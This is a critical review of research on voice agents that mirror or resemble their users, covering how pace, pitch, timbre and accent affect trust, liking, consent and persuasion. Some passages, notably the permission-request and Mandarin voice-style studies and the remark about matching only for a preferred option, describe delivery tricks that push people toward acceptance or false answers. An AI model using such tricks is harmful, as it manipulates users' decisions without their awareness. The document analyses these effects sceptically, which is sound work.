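The best-known result comes from *Automated Pitch Convergence Improves Learning in a Social, Teachable Robot* (Lubold, Walker and colleagues, 2018), which reports that pupils learned significantly more from teaching the friendly, pitch-matching version of the robot Nico than from teaching the impersonal one (p = 0.005). Which of the three versions pupils taught accounted for about 16% of the variation in learning. But friendly talk alone produced about 0.19 of the 0.27 improvement, and adding pitch matching made no significant difference (p = 0.6), so the paper's title overstates the effect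 of pitch matching. Boys gained more when Nico also matched their pitch (0.34 against 0.13), while girls gained slightly less (0.13 against 0.17). Whether this difference was significant depended on the analysis.

Only the Emma experiment tested matching without friendly talk, and the Emma that matched without being friendly had the lowest scores for both rapport and learning. Pupils learned significantly less from teaching her than from teaching the friendly, matching Emma (p = 0.03). The difference between her and the impersonal Emma is less certain (p = 0.08), partly because the impersonal Emma's pupils started with much higher test scores (48% against 28%). After adjustment for this, final scores were 52% with the impersonal Emma and 42% with the matching one. The experiment had no friendly Emma with an ordinary voice, so the friendly, matching version may have succeeded entirely because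 of what she said.

Quinn's social presence was about 0.8 standard deviations higher when the friendly Quinn also matched the student's pitch, which is the best evidence that matching adds something to friendly talk. But this only brought it back to the level of the impersonal Quinn. Perhaps friendly words sounded false in a voice that didn't adapt to the student, and matching corrected a problem that the friendly talk had created. Ratings of rapport hardly changed. Quinn's matching showed no effect on learning either, but the test was too easy to detect one, since more than half of the students with room to improve reached a perfect score. *Pitch It Right*, a study in which a robot of Nico's type taught schoolchildren foreign words, also found that moving the robot's pitch towards the children's had no significant effect on learning.

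Lubold also tried to measure rapport from behaviour by counting how often students praised the robot, thanked it, used its name or said "we". With Quinn, women did this less than half as often when the friendly robot matched their pitch (28 times on average, against 72). This may not mean they felt less rapport, because the women who talked this way most had rated Quinn's social presence lower. Such language correlated with higher ratings of rapport among Nico's pupils (r = 0.32) but lower ratings among Emma's (r = −0.29). A simple count can't measure rapport reliably, since a student might use a robot's name because she feels close to it, or because she doesn't and is trying to get its attention.

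### Robots that synchronize with their users

In *Creating Prosodic Synchrony for a Robot Co-player in a Speech-controlled Game*, Sadoughi, Pereira and colleagues (2017) tested a robot called Sammy with 40 children aged 4 to 10. Each child steered a cartoon mole through a video game with the robot, one saying "go" and the other "jump". In earlier games between two children, the players' voices had been more alike when they were most engaged. The researchers trained a statistical model on 43 of these pairs to predict how a partner would sound, given one child's pitch and loudness.

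Sammy had more than 3,500 recordings of the two words. The synchronizing version chose from the 50 closest to the model's prediction, favoring those whose length suited the child's speech. The other version picked at random from the rest. Each child played two levels of the game with one version and then two with the other. Annotators who could see only the child scored willingness to keep playing from 1 to 7.

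Whether Sammy synchronized made no significant difference overall, but the order of the two versions did. The 21 children who met the synchronizing version first averaged 4.90 across the session, compared with 4.52 for the 19 who met it second, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Sadoughi and colleagues suggest that early synchrony has a lasting effect. The first group's pitch followed Sammy's fairly closely while Sammy was synchronizing (r = 0.40) and slightly after it stopped (r = 0.10).

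That would be important for designers, since the first few minutes with an agent would matter most. But every child played with both versions, so the result compares two groups of about 20 children, and one group may simply have liked the game more. The researchers also report an interaction between version and order, but this is equivalent to the same comparison. In their tests, they treated the four levels each child played as four independent cases. If a child's scores hardly varied from level to level, a test with one score per child would give a p-value of about 0.1. The difference also appeared only in children aged seven and over.

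The effect, if real, may reflect children's dislike of the other Sammy rather than a benefit of matching. That version avoided the most suitable recordings, so a child who spoke softly would often have heard a shout in reply. The experiment had no robot with a steady voice to compare with the two versions.

In *Vocal Synchrony of Robots Boosts Positive Affective Empathy*, Nishimura, Nakamura and colleagues (2021) used scripted conversations, which makes it easier to attribute an effect to the voice. Participants (probably about 25, judging by the reported statistics) read cheerful dialogues aloud in Japanese with a humanoid robot, on subjects such as favourite foods and an invitation to the cinema. In one condition, the robot matched their speech rate, pitch and volume. Participants rated this version much higher for friendliness, fun, emotional connection and how well it seemed to listen,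 apparently by 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations.

These are the largest effects in this area of research, and they may be inflated. Participants heard both versions, and one question asked whether they had felt synchrony, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Physical responses are harder to change to please a researcher, and the effects on them were much smaller. Sensors on the skin and on the muscles used for frowning and smiling recorded differences of about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. All three differences were significant only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction, instead of ordinary two-sided tests. The other robot may also have been a mismatching one, since a published peer review of the study calls that condition "de-synchronization".

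### Matching wording as well as voice

Two papers from 2019 often appear in discussions of mirroring and trust, but one involved no vocal matching and the other combined it with word matching. *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (2019), by Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues at Apple, studied "chattiness". A hidden experimenter scored each request from 1 to 5 for how talkative it was, and the assistant gave a reply with the same score. A terse question about the weather got "74 and clear." The chattiest reply began with "Well, my sources are telling me" and ended with advice to leave the sweater at home.

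The 20 participants, 17 of them men, rated trustworthiness at 4.0 before the study and 4.46 afterwards, on a seven-point scale whose midpoint was 4. The increase was about 1.1 standard deviations, but only because the ratings varied so little. There was no control group, and everyone used the mirroring assistant last, after one that was always chatty and one that was always brief, so familiarity could explain the increase. The first survey also asked about people's use of digital assistants in general, few of which had a human operator to prevent misunderstandings. Voice did play a part in a separate analysis, in which software used pitch, energy and other acoustic features to work out how chatty a speaker was. A later assistant could therefore use a person's voice to decide how much to say, without changing its own voice.

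*An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that matched seven features of the user's speech, four of wording and three of voice. The agent generated ten possible replies and favoured those that resembled the user's speech in length, repetition and use of pronouns. It then adjusted its pitch, loudness and pace to follow changes in the user's, averaging over the last five utterances to avoid abrupt shifts in style. Thirty people talked to it for 15 to 20 minutes, half of them with the matching switched off.

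Hoegen and colleagues divided users by conversational style, following the linguist Deborah Tannen. "High involvement" speakers talk fast and loudly and overlap with others, while "high consideration" speakers pause more and leave others room. High consideration speakers found the matching agent more trustworthy, but high involvement speakers did not. The researchers had predicted that high consideration speakers would respond more, which makes the result more credible than a pattern found afterwards. However, only 14 users were high consideration speakers, nine with the matching agent and five without. In an ordinary t-test, groups that small have to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations to reach significance, so a significant result will probably exaggerate the true effect. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers state that style matching increases users' trust, without limiting the claim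 to high consideration speakers.

Since all seven features changed together, the experiment can't show whether the voice contributed anything. Researchers would need to test one agent that matched only the words and another that matched only the voice. The distinction matters more now than in 2019 because a language model already adapts its wording to the user, so a company deciding whether to add vocal mirroring needs to know what further effect matching the voice would have.

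### Why an agent may be liked more but not relied on more

Some of these experiments found higher ratings of warmth or trustworthiness, but the advice games found no consistent preference for following a mirroring helper. The agents, tasks and languages all differed, so this contrast is only suggestive. Liking and reliance can also go together, as they did for the women in the Slovak adventure game.

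The difference may be partly because most of the tasks in this section gave people no reason to rely on the agent. Lubold's students were teaching the robot, so they were supposed to check its answers however much they liked it. The children playing with Sammy showed how much they wanted to continue, but not whether they would have believed what it told them. Hoegen's agent did offer travel tips, but in one conversation it interrupted a user who was asking about afternoon tea, then said it didn't know anywhere to have it. A user could like such an agent without relying on it to plan a trip.

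People also judge warmth and ability separately, so they can like a voice better without clearly thinking the speaker more intelligent. In the experiment by Hackney and colleagues on fixed voices, students gave the outgoing female voice 3.35 out of 5 for likeability and the reserved one 2.79 (p = 0.008). For intelligence, the scores were 3.63 and 3.41, not a significant difference. This experiment didn't test mirroring. The players in the experiment by Gálvez and colleagues were looking for the smarter of two helpers, and a pleasant manner was little evidence of intelligence.

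In the card game, players switched helpers after bad advice, which could have hidden a slight preference for one of them. Liking might still be expected to show in their choices, since they lost nothing by asking the helper they preferred, but they didn't know the choice was free of risk.

People also risk nothing by rating an agent, but they can lose money by relying on its bad advice. Suppose the airline caller from the first section likes the mirroring agent better than a static one but thinks each has an 80% chance of being right about a $300 refund. If she acts on the answer without checking it, and a wrong answer would lose her the whole refund, her expected loss is $60 with either agent. If checking takes only a minute, she should check both agents' answers. She might reasonably call the agent she likes more, but she shouldn't believe it because she likes it.

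Liking and trust could become connected over time. If a caller keeps returning to an agent because she enjoys talking to it, and it is usually right, she may stop checking its answers. These experiments were too short to test that, as even Lubold's longest sessions took only about 90 minutes.

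## Voices that resemble the listener's own

A company can also make an agent sound like its user by choosing a similar voice before the conversation starts and keeping it fixed. People rate voices like their own as slightly more trustworthy, and sales pitches seem to succeed more often when the speaker sounds like the buyer. But the main studies concern timbre, which doesn't change when an agent mirrors pace, pitch and loudness.

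### Personality and accent

The idea that people might prefer a machine that sounds like them comes largely from Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee. In *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?* (2001), they tested synthetic voices designed to convey a personality. Hackney and colleagues report that people preferred the voice whose personality matched their own. According to an earlier paper from Hackney's group, *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), this happened even when personality was irrelevant to what the voice was saying.

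Listeners infer extraversion partly from loudness and vocal effort, so an agent matched to an outgoing user would probably speak more loudly than one matched to a shy user. Personality matching therefore overlaps with mirroring, but the agent wouldn't become quieter when an outgoing user did.

Later studies disagree about how much personality matching helps. Braun and colleagues found in 2019 that drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs, and less when it didn't. An assistant's choice of words can also show its personality, so this isn't clear evidence about voices. In a 2023 study of conversations about mental health, Maxim and colleagues found that people generally preferred an introverted agent. Hackney and colleagues suggest that people feel more in control of a sensitive conversation when the agent is introverted.

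Designers can also match accents in advance. In an experiment mentioned in the first section, listeners preferred agents with their own accent regardless of expertise, which is bad for calibrated trust. But an accent also suggests a speaker's origin and class. The housewives who wrote more for an interviewer with a standard accent seem to have responded to prestige, and accents also matter in the investment games described in the next section. A bank that gave every customer a local voice might please those who are proud of their accent and put off those who associate it with low status.

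### Voiceprints

Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, measured resemblance with speaker verification software, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person. They trained a neural network on about 1,000 hours of German speech from some 10,000 people. The network turns each recording into 256 numbers, called a voiceprint. During training, it learns to give similar voiceprints to recordings of the same person and different ones to recordings of different people. The similarity of two voiceprints, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

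similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one voiceprint by its counterpart in the other and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two voiceprints. Scores run from −1 to 1, with higher scores for more similar voices. If voiceprints had two numbers instead of 256, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

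In the main experiment, 93 people recorded sentences and later rated 100 strangers of their own gender, hearing at most five seconds of each. The researchers chose strangers whose voiceprints ranged from very unlike the participant's to fairly close to it. They had already run four experiments to find out what voiceprints measure and whether people prefer average voices.

| What listeners judged | What the researchers compared it with | Median correlation |
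|---|---|---|
| How alike two strangers sounded | Similarity of the strangers' voiceprints | 0.37 |
| The same, with fewer voices | Similarity of the strangers' voiceprints | 0.23 |
| How much a stranger sounded like them | Similarity to the listener's voiceprint | 0.11 |
| How trustworthy a stranger sounded | Closeness to the average voice | 0.04 |
| How likable a stranger sounded | Similarity to the listener's voiceprint | 0.15 |
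| How trustworthy a stranger sounded | Similarity to the listener's voiceprint | 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a listener's ratings, and for a quarter of the listeners the correlation was 0.06 or lower. Jaggy and colleagues report that their statistical model explains 19% of the variance, but that figure includes differences between generous and harsh raters, which are unrelated to resemblance.

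The effect grew with similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted curve for trustworthiness rises from 0.50 at a similarity of 0 to about 0.53 at 0.25 and 0.61 at 0.5. A clone of the user's voice could resemble it more closely than almost any stranger's voice does, so it might have a larger effect. Jaggy and colleagues warn that companies or propagandists could use this effect to influence people, since software can now clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. However, they didn't test cloned voices, so extending the curve to them would be a guess.

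It's also unclear whether resemblance caused the higher ratings. Voiceprints predicted how much people trusted a voice slightly better than they predicted how much people thought it sounded like their own (0.16 against 0.11, in different groups). People may respond to a likeness they don't notice, or the voiceprints could reflect something else, such as age. If most participants were young and everyone trusted young voices more, the voices closest to the participants' would get higher ratings even if resemblance had no effect. The researchers' model allowed for differences between listeners but not for some speakers being more appealing to everyone. A better test would be whether people who sound like the speaker rate the same clip higher than people who don't.

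### Timbre in sales pitches

Marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun and her colleagues studied decisions about money as well as ratings in *Vocal similarity, timbre and persuasion in consumer-spokesperson interactions* (2026). The study covers sales pitches on the television show *Shark Tank*, where entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money, and on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. According to *UC research* (2026), a University of Cincinnati news article about the work, voices similar to the listener's were more persuasive in both the pitches and four experiments.

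In the 2023 dissertation *A Threat or a Promise?*, which includes an earlier version of this research, Hyun describes how to measure timbre. Software calculates numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, that summarize how a voice's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. These numbers can differ between two people saying the same words at the same pitch, much as a violin and a flute sound different playing the same note.

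The team analysed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank* and compared the entrepreneurs' timbre with the investors'. The show aired only about 300 episodes in that time, with about four pitches each, so the figure probably counts each pitch once for every investor who heard it. If so, several of these pairings share the same product and speaker, and the sample provides much less independent evidence than 7,000 separate pitches would.

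In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun says that timbre still mattered after the researchers controlled for gender and pitch. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that investors backed founders of their own sex. But investors may also favour founders of their own age, region or education, who are more likely to sound like them. The investors are also practised television speakers, so a founder who is relaxed on camera may sound more like them than a nervous one, and may also have a better-prepared business. Because the founders' voices weren't randomly assigned, field data can't rule out these explanations unless researchers measure each factor.

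The evidence from Kickstarter is less direct. Hyun's team had no recordings of the backers, so they measured how close each speaker's voice was to an average voice, on the theory that an average voice sounds familiar to most people. Across 2,000 campaigns, speakers closer to the average did better. But Jaggy and colleagues found that average voices were no more likable than unusual ones and hardly more trustworthy. Perhaps closeness to the average partly reflects a recording without music or background noise, which would also suggest a well-run campaign. The university's article describes the benefit as a higher "success rate by hundreds of dollars per contributor", which can't be right as worded because a success rate isn't an amount of money.

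In the four experiments, participants listened to advertisements and trusted speakers more when the voices were similar to their own. Hyun also found, in a dissertation reporting five laboratory studies, that people were more likely to accept a recommendation from a similar voice, whether it was human or generated by AI. This is the best evidence that resemblance affects behaviour and not just ratings. Experimenters can't choose participants' voices, so unless they tailor the speaker's voice to each listener, participants who sound like a speaker may also share the speaker's background.

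Hyun argues that similarity matters most when people have little other information. In the dissertation, the advantage of an average voice on Kickstarter was smaller for campaigns that the site's staff had endorsed. If the same holds for voice agents, resemblance should matter less for an airline the caller already knows than for an unfamiliar company selling by phone. Hyun also suspects that a voice too close to the listener's own would seem creepy. None of the AI voices in the experiments was an exact copy, so the experiments don't show at what point resemblance becomes unpleasant.

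Researchers could test the effect of resemblance in real sales calls by randomly assigning the agent's voice. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, did this for other vocal qualities in five experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls. No voice worked best for everyone. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one, and the effects varied with the customer's gender and the product's price. A company that also compared the assigned voice with each customer's own could find out whether resemblance increases sales, but it would need customers' permission to analyse their voices.

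### Cloned voices and extraversion

In contrast to these positive results, Hackney and colleagues found no overall effect of matching the agent's extraversion to the listener's in a 2025 experiment with cloned voices and 146 students. The students heard only five-minute recordings and never talked with the agent.

The researchers' main test doesn't really measure whether students prefer voices that match their own personality. They correlated each student's extraversion with how much the student liked the first voice, pooling those who heard an outgoing voice with those who heard a reserved one (ρ = 0.12). If people like matching voices, more extraverted students should like the outgoing voices more and the reserved ones less, and pooling the groups would cancel out these opposite effects.

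Whichever voice they heard first, students showed no sign of preferring one with a personality like their own. Among the 78 who first heard an outgoing voice, extraversion had almost no relation to liking (ρ = −0.02). Among the 68 who first heard a reserved voice, more outgoing students liked it more (ρ = 0.28, p = 0.019), the reverse of what similarity-attraction predicts. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07), and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

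This result doesn't contradict Jaggy and colleagues' findings, because two outgoing people can have very different timbres. The experiment was also too small to detect a weak effect. With 78 students, a correlation of −0.02 is compatible with true values from about −0.24 to 0.20, a range that includes the correlations Jaggy and colleagues found. In the group's earlier study, listeners couldn't reliably tell the outgoing male voice from the reserved one. Nearly half of the 146 students heard those male voices first, so they may not have heard any personality to match with their own.

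Each type of voice also came from a single speaker, so students who disliked the reserved woman may have disliked something about her voice other than its reserve. The questionnaire measured likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety, among other things, but didn't ask directly about trust. Hackney and colleagues suggest that a voice's fit with its topic may matter more than its fit with the listener, but they used only one topic, so this remains to be tested.

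### Accidental copies of the user's voice

In the studies so far, someone deliberately chose or measured the resemblance, but a speech-to-speech model can also copy its user's voice by mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that on rare occasions during testing, the model answered in a voice like the user's. One likely reason is that such a model learns to continue recordings, and the recording it continues includes the user's voice. The model also has to learn that the next turn belongs to a different speaker.

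OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use a few preset voices, recorded with actors, and added a filter that checked the audio as the model produced it and blocked any that didn't match the chosen voice. In OpenAI's tests, the filter caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms were false in English and 5% in other languages. In ordinary use, genuine deviations are probably much rarer than in a test set, so a larger share of alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter might end more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English.

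Later documents contain less about the problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, from July 2026, states that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default" when testers tried the models without the surrounding safeguards. This suggests that the models now resist copying people, but a test of requested imitation differs from a test for spontaneous copying, and OpenAI gives no rate for the latter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card for a conversational voice model, doesn't mention copying the user's voice and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations.

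Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) reports a related fault in Google's translation software. The translating voice can change after a long pause, or fail to change when several people speak in quick succession. Google doesn't say whether the voice drifts towards that of the person speaking. If it does drift that way, a listener might attribute the translation to the wrong person, which is a different problem from trusting an agent too much.

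None of these documents reports how users reacted to hearing their own voices. Jaggy and colleagues' curve would predict more trust, while Hyun's suspicion about exact copies would predict discomfort. A sudden change of voice mid-conversation would probably alarm even people who might have liked the new voice from the start.

### From resemblance to mirroring

Jaggy and colleagues equalized the volume of their clips, and Hyun's team controlled for pitch. These choices were sensible for studying timbre, but they removed much of what a mirroring agent changes. Buller and Aune's research is closest to mirroring because they varied the speaker's pace. Their later experiment found no direct effect of similarity on compliance. Jaggy and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers shifted the pitch of recordings by 20 Hz or the loudness by 10 decibels. Listeners preferred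 the recordings with altered loudness, and the experimenters attributed this to those recordings being more similar to the original voice. Jaggy and colleagues reply that people probably recognized themselves in those recordings, and that shifting the pitch makes a voice sound artificial.

Even if similar pitch and pace increase trust, mirroring won't always make the voices more alike. Under the percentage rule described earlier, a mirroring agent can end up further from the user's pace than a static one. A designer who wanted resemblance would have to copy the user's actual pace, or choose a suitable pace at the start and keep it.

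A fixed voice also can't show that the agent is paying attention. If people value mirroring because the agent seems to respond to them, studies of resemblance won't measure that benefit. They also won't measure the annoyance of an agent that copies every hesitation. An experiment could separate the effects of resemblance and responsiveness by giving people an agent with a similar or dissimilar timbre, and having its pace follow either theirs or a recording of another user's. An agent that followed the recording would vary its pace just as much, but without responding to the user. If people trusted it as much as an agent that followed their own pace, responsiveness probably wouldn't be the reason for their trust.

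## Vocal delivery and what people agree to

An agent's voice can affect which products people choose and how much they entrust to a partner, at least when little is at stake. Most of the evidence comes from voices with a fixed style, and none of the agents in this section mirrored its user's voice, so any effect of mirroring on behaviour has to be inferred.

### Spoken permission requests

Voice apps may have to ask for personal data aloud. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether speeding up one word in a request could change people's answers. They had a synthetic British voice read a request from an imaginary fitness app to 594 people in the UK. The request ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept", and people answered by clicking a button. Some heard both words at the usual pace, some heard "Decline"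 20% faster, and others heard "Accept" 20% faster.

The requests also differed in scope. The mildest was for the person's fitness goals and gender, with a promise to delete them after the interaction. The most intrusive was for their medical history, which the company could use in any way it thought helpful, keep for ten years and share worldwide.

| Request | Usual pace | Faster "Decline" | Faster "Accept" |
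|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 87.3% accepted | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Moderately intrusive | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| Very intrusive | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

Speeding up "Accept" produced the highest acceptance rate for two of the three requests, although the researchers had expected it to lead to more refusals because a hurried word would stand out less. The differences between voices weren't significant for any single request. But both altered voices seemed to increase acceptance, so the researchers combined them and found a significant effect (p = 0.047). The odds of accepting were about 1.5 times as high with an altered voice, which would raise a 50% acceptance rate to 60%.

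This is weak evidence, because the researchers combined the two groups only after their prediction had failed. They also excluded people who spent less than 18 seconds on the page, too little time to hear the whole request. This rule was sensible but wasn't in their registered plan, and a result so close to the 0.05 threshold could depend on such choices. Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that equal emphasis makes people reflect, while unequal emphasis makes them fall back on habit, but they advise caution. The content of the request mattered much more than its delivery.

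If the effect is real, people seem not to have noticed it. Those who heard an altered word didn't rate the pace as more important to their decision or regret their choice more.

In an earlier experiment with 343 people, the same team compared spoken requests with written ones. People were less willing to accept the moderately intrusive request when they heard it than when they read it, but the other two requests showed no reliable difference. One participant wrote that the AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all".

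### Styles of voice in Mandarin

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*. They used a commercial Mandarin synthesizer to make a neutral female voice and five others: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. Each style had a normal and an exaggerated version. The 36 participants, whose average age was 22.6, used a website that imitated voice shopping and a question-answering service. In some tasks they chose between options, one of which the researchers wanted them to pick. In others they rated their trust or their intention to buy on a seven-point scale.

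In the shopping task, 2.9% of participants chose the target product when the voice was neutral, 35.3% when it was authoritative and 61.7% when it was exaggeratedly authoritative. In the question-answering task, where the target was false information, the normal authoritative voice raised the share of participants who chose it from 22.7% to 77.3%. The emotional voice had a similar effect in that task, but no style worked best in every task.

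Zhang and colleagues describe the shopping result as an increase of 2,027.6%, which is correct but reflects the low starting point as much as the voice. The percentages match 1, 12 and 21 people out of 34. If participants chose among three products, as a diagram in the paper suggests, about a third should have picked the target by chance, so something besides the voice must have made it unpopular. The same voice might have a smaller effect on how often people choose an ordinary product.

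It's also hard to tell which part of the delivery mattered. The normal authoritative voice was about 10 Hz lower than the neutral one and 13% slower, but it was also noticeably rougher. The researchers designed the urgent voice to be fast, but they measured it as slower than the neutral voice. The results therefore apply to whole styles and don't show what a given change in pace or pitch would do.

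Sometimes a voice affected choices and trust in opposite directions. In the question-answering scenario, the friendly voice raised the share of participants choosing the false option from 34.8% to 55.9%. In a separate task, it lowered trust in false statements from 4.91 to 4.42. One participant found the voice too casual for the subject. The tasks used different material, so the results don't clearly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to use trust ratings to predict what people will choose.

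### Trusting a partner with money

*The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* (Torre, White and colleagues, 2023) measured trust by how much people invested. In each round, a player had a notional £8 and could invest any part of it with a partner, who received three times that amount and decided how much to return. If the player invested £5, the partner received £15. If the partner then returned 150% of the investment, or £7.50, the player would end the round with £10.50.

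The partners were computer programs with recorded human voices. Twelve women, three for each of four British accents, recorded the sentences that players heard before each decision. The researchers programmed some partners to be generous, returning 120% to 240% of the investment, and others to be mean, returning 0% to 120%. The analysis covered 83 players, who each played 20 rounds with each of four partners.

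Players invested an average of £4.55 with partners who had a standard southern English accent, and between £4.14 and £4.26 with those from Plymouth, London or Birmingham. They also learned from experience, investing £6.14 with generous partners and £2.40 with mean ones, so the partner's behaviour made about ten times as much difference as the accent. But the accent effect didn't measurably shrink over the 20 rounds (p = 0.42), even though players could see how much each partner returned.

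This persistence matters for calibrated trust. Players invested £2.72 with mean partners who had a standard accent and £2.09 with those who had a Birmingham accent. If mean partners returned 60% on average, the middle of their range, the extra 63p would cost a player about 25p a round. However, nobody lost real money. Some of the difference may also come from individual voices, since there were only three speakers for each accent and the statistical model allowed for differences between players but not between speakers.

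Torre and colleagues also report that players invested more with partners who articulated more slowly. This result came from an exploratory analysis and appeared only after they removed one Birmingham speaker whose speech was unusually slow and low-pitched. With her included, higher pitch appeared to increase investment, but pace didn't. The researchers suggest that moderately slow speech sounds careful and cooperative, while very slow speech lowers trust. That may be right, but one unusual speaker is too little evidence to establish it. The study also compared different people speaking at their natural pace, so players may have liked something else about the slower speakers.

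As in the Mandarin experiment, players' ratings didn't always match their behaviour. When they later rated other speakers with the same accents, they rated the Birmingham accent lowest of the four. But in the game, they had given generous partners with a Birmingham accent as much as generous partners with the standard accent.

### Perceived risk

People may also take more risks with an agent because its voice makes them worry less. In research by Andrew Chen and colleagues at the University of Kansas, people who found their voice assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlikeness seemed to reduce perceived risk mainly through enjoyment (KU News, *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, 2026).

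This was a survey of 277 users, not an experiment, so it can't establish the cause and effect that the headline suggests. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which checks how well a proposed chain of causes fits the correlations between people's answers. Other chains may fit equally well. For example, people who worry less about security may find it easier to enjoy an assistant, and enthusiasts may give favourable answers to every question. The survey also covered humanlike qualities in general, so it can't isolate the effect of prosody.

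A humanlike voice may lower perceived risk without changing what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style. The combinations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second experiment, presenting information about the issue was among the best ways to change people's minds but the least effective way to get them to act, for example by signing a petition.

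### Persuasion by voice and by text

AI can persuade people through text alone, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it did so better than skilled people. It is less clear what speech adds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), debates with a language model changed people's opinions more than conversations on unrelated topics did, whether the debates were written (32 people) or spoken (24 people). Groups this small could reveal a difference between speech and text only if it were at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. People in the spoken debates also saw a transcript, so they could read the arguments as well as hear them. The model received only a transcript of what they said, so it couldn't have responded to their tone.

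*Future You* (2025) compares text, voice and an animated avatar in conversations with an AI version of the user's future self. Hope rose by 0.33 points with text and 0.37 with voice, and none of the three formats had a clear advantage. Although hope is different from agreement, this result doesn't suggest that speech makes such a conversation more powerful.

Larger experiments have varied the voice itself. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents tried to change the political views of 4,300 people over the phone. The researchers gave every agent the same instructions and randomly assigned it a male or female voice. Neither voice was more persuasive overall, but female voices did worse when they argued for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. In their sales experiments, Jia and colleagues tested wording as well as tone and found that statements worked better than questions. The apparent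 age of the voice made no overall difference.

Agreeing on the phone to pay is also easier than actually paying. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who had fallen behind on loans. AI callers were much less successful than human ones at getting borrowers to repay. Having people take over after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. The AI's voice may be partly responsible, but borrowers may also feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, in which case a better voice wouldn't solve the problem.

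Subtle influence can also be weaker in ordinary use than in an experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports on a field experiment with 3,160 chatbot users. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. Vocal delivery might work differently because it is present in every reply, whatever the topic. But a small effect in one session may not add up over many.

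### Agents that match wording

Language models already copy how people write. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, one user put "lol thank you" in brackets and the AI began its reply with a bracketed "LOL". Researchers have begun to test whether mirroring a user's wording in this way makes an agent more persuasive.

In the bachelor's thesis *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, Buckley McMahon (2026) had participants debate two chatbots in writing on topics such as whether the driving age should be 21 worldwide. Both chatbots argued against the participant's position, but one matched the participant's style and the other avoided it. Participants changed their minds more after debating the chatbot that avoided their style and said they trusted the one that matched it more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

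The mismatched chatbot also differed in ways that could have made it more convincing. To keep its style consistent, Buckley McMahon told it to act as either an analyst who relied on facts or a formal policy adviser. If information changes attitudes, the analyst had an advantage unrelated to mismatching. The matched chatbot was always called Star and the mismatched one Sun, so a preference for one name would have looked like an effect of style.

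Matching may even reduce trust. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) argues that users may see a chatbot's changing style as random or unstable instead of attentive, which would make the chatbot less credible. The same could happen with a voice that speeds up and slows down for no apparent reason.

### From delivery to mirroring

Only two agents in these studies were designed to mirror their users, Buckley McMahon's matched chatbot and the companion chatbot in *The Adaptation Paradox*, and both mirrored writing style rather than voice. The other results may also apply to vocal mirroring, because delivery can change what people do and mirroring changes delivery. The changes in delivery are also similar in size. The authoritative Mandarin voice was 13% slower than the neutral one, and the card-game helpers in Buenos Aires could change their pace by up to 25%.

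However, a fixed style pushes every caller in the same direction, while mirroring can push different callers in opposite directions. Suppose that half of an agent's callers accept an offer at its normal pace, and that speaking 10% more slowly raises this to 52%, while speaking 10% faster lowers it to 48%. An agent that always spoke slowly would gain two percentage points. An agent that mirrored its callers, slowing down for half of them and speeding up for the other half, would change who accepted but not how many, unless being matched had an effect of its own.

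Some of these experiments also depended on a contrast between the options. Leschanowsky and colleagues changed the pace of one word relative to another, and Zhang and colleagues appear to have used the special voice only for the option they wanted people to choose. A mirroring agent that sped up its whole reply would say "Accept" and "Decline" equally fast. A company could restore the contrast by having the agent match the user only while describing the company's preferred option, but that would be closer to the permission experiment than to ordinary mirroring.

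Accent and roughness of voice are a further problem, because an agent that mirrors pace, pitch and loudness changes neither. Torre and colleagues checked whether players invested more with partners who shared their accent and found no significant difference (p = 0.83). They hadn't designed the experiment to test this, but the result doesn't support the idea that resemblance caused the accent effect.

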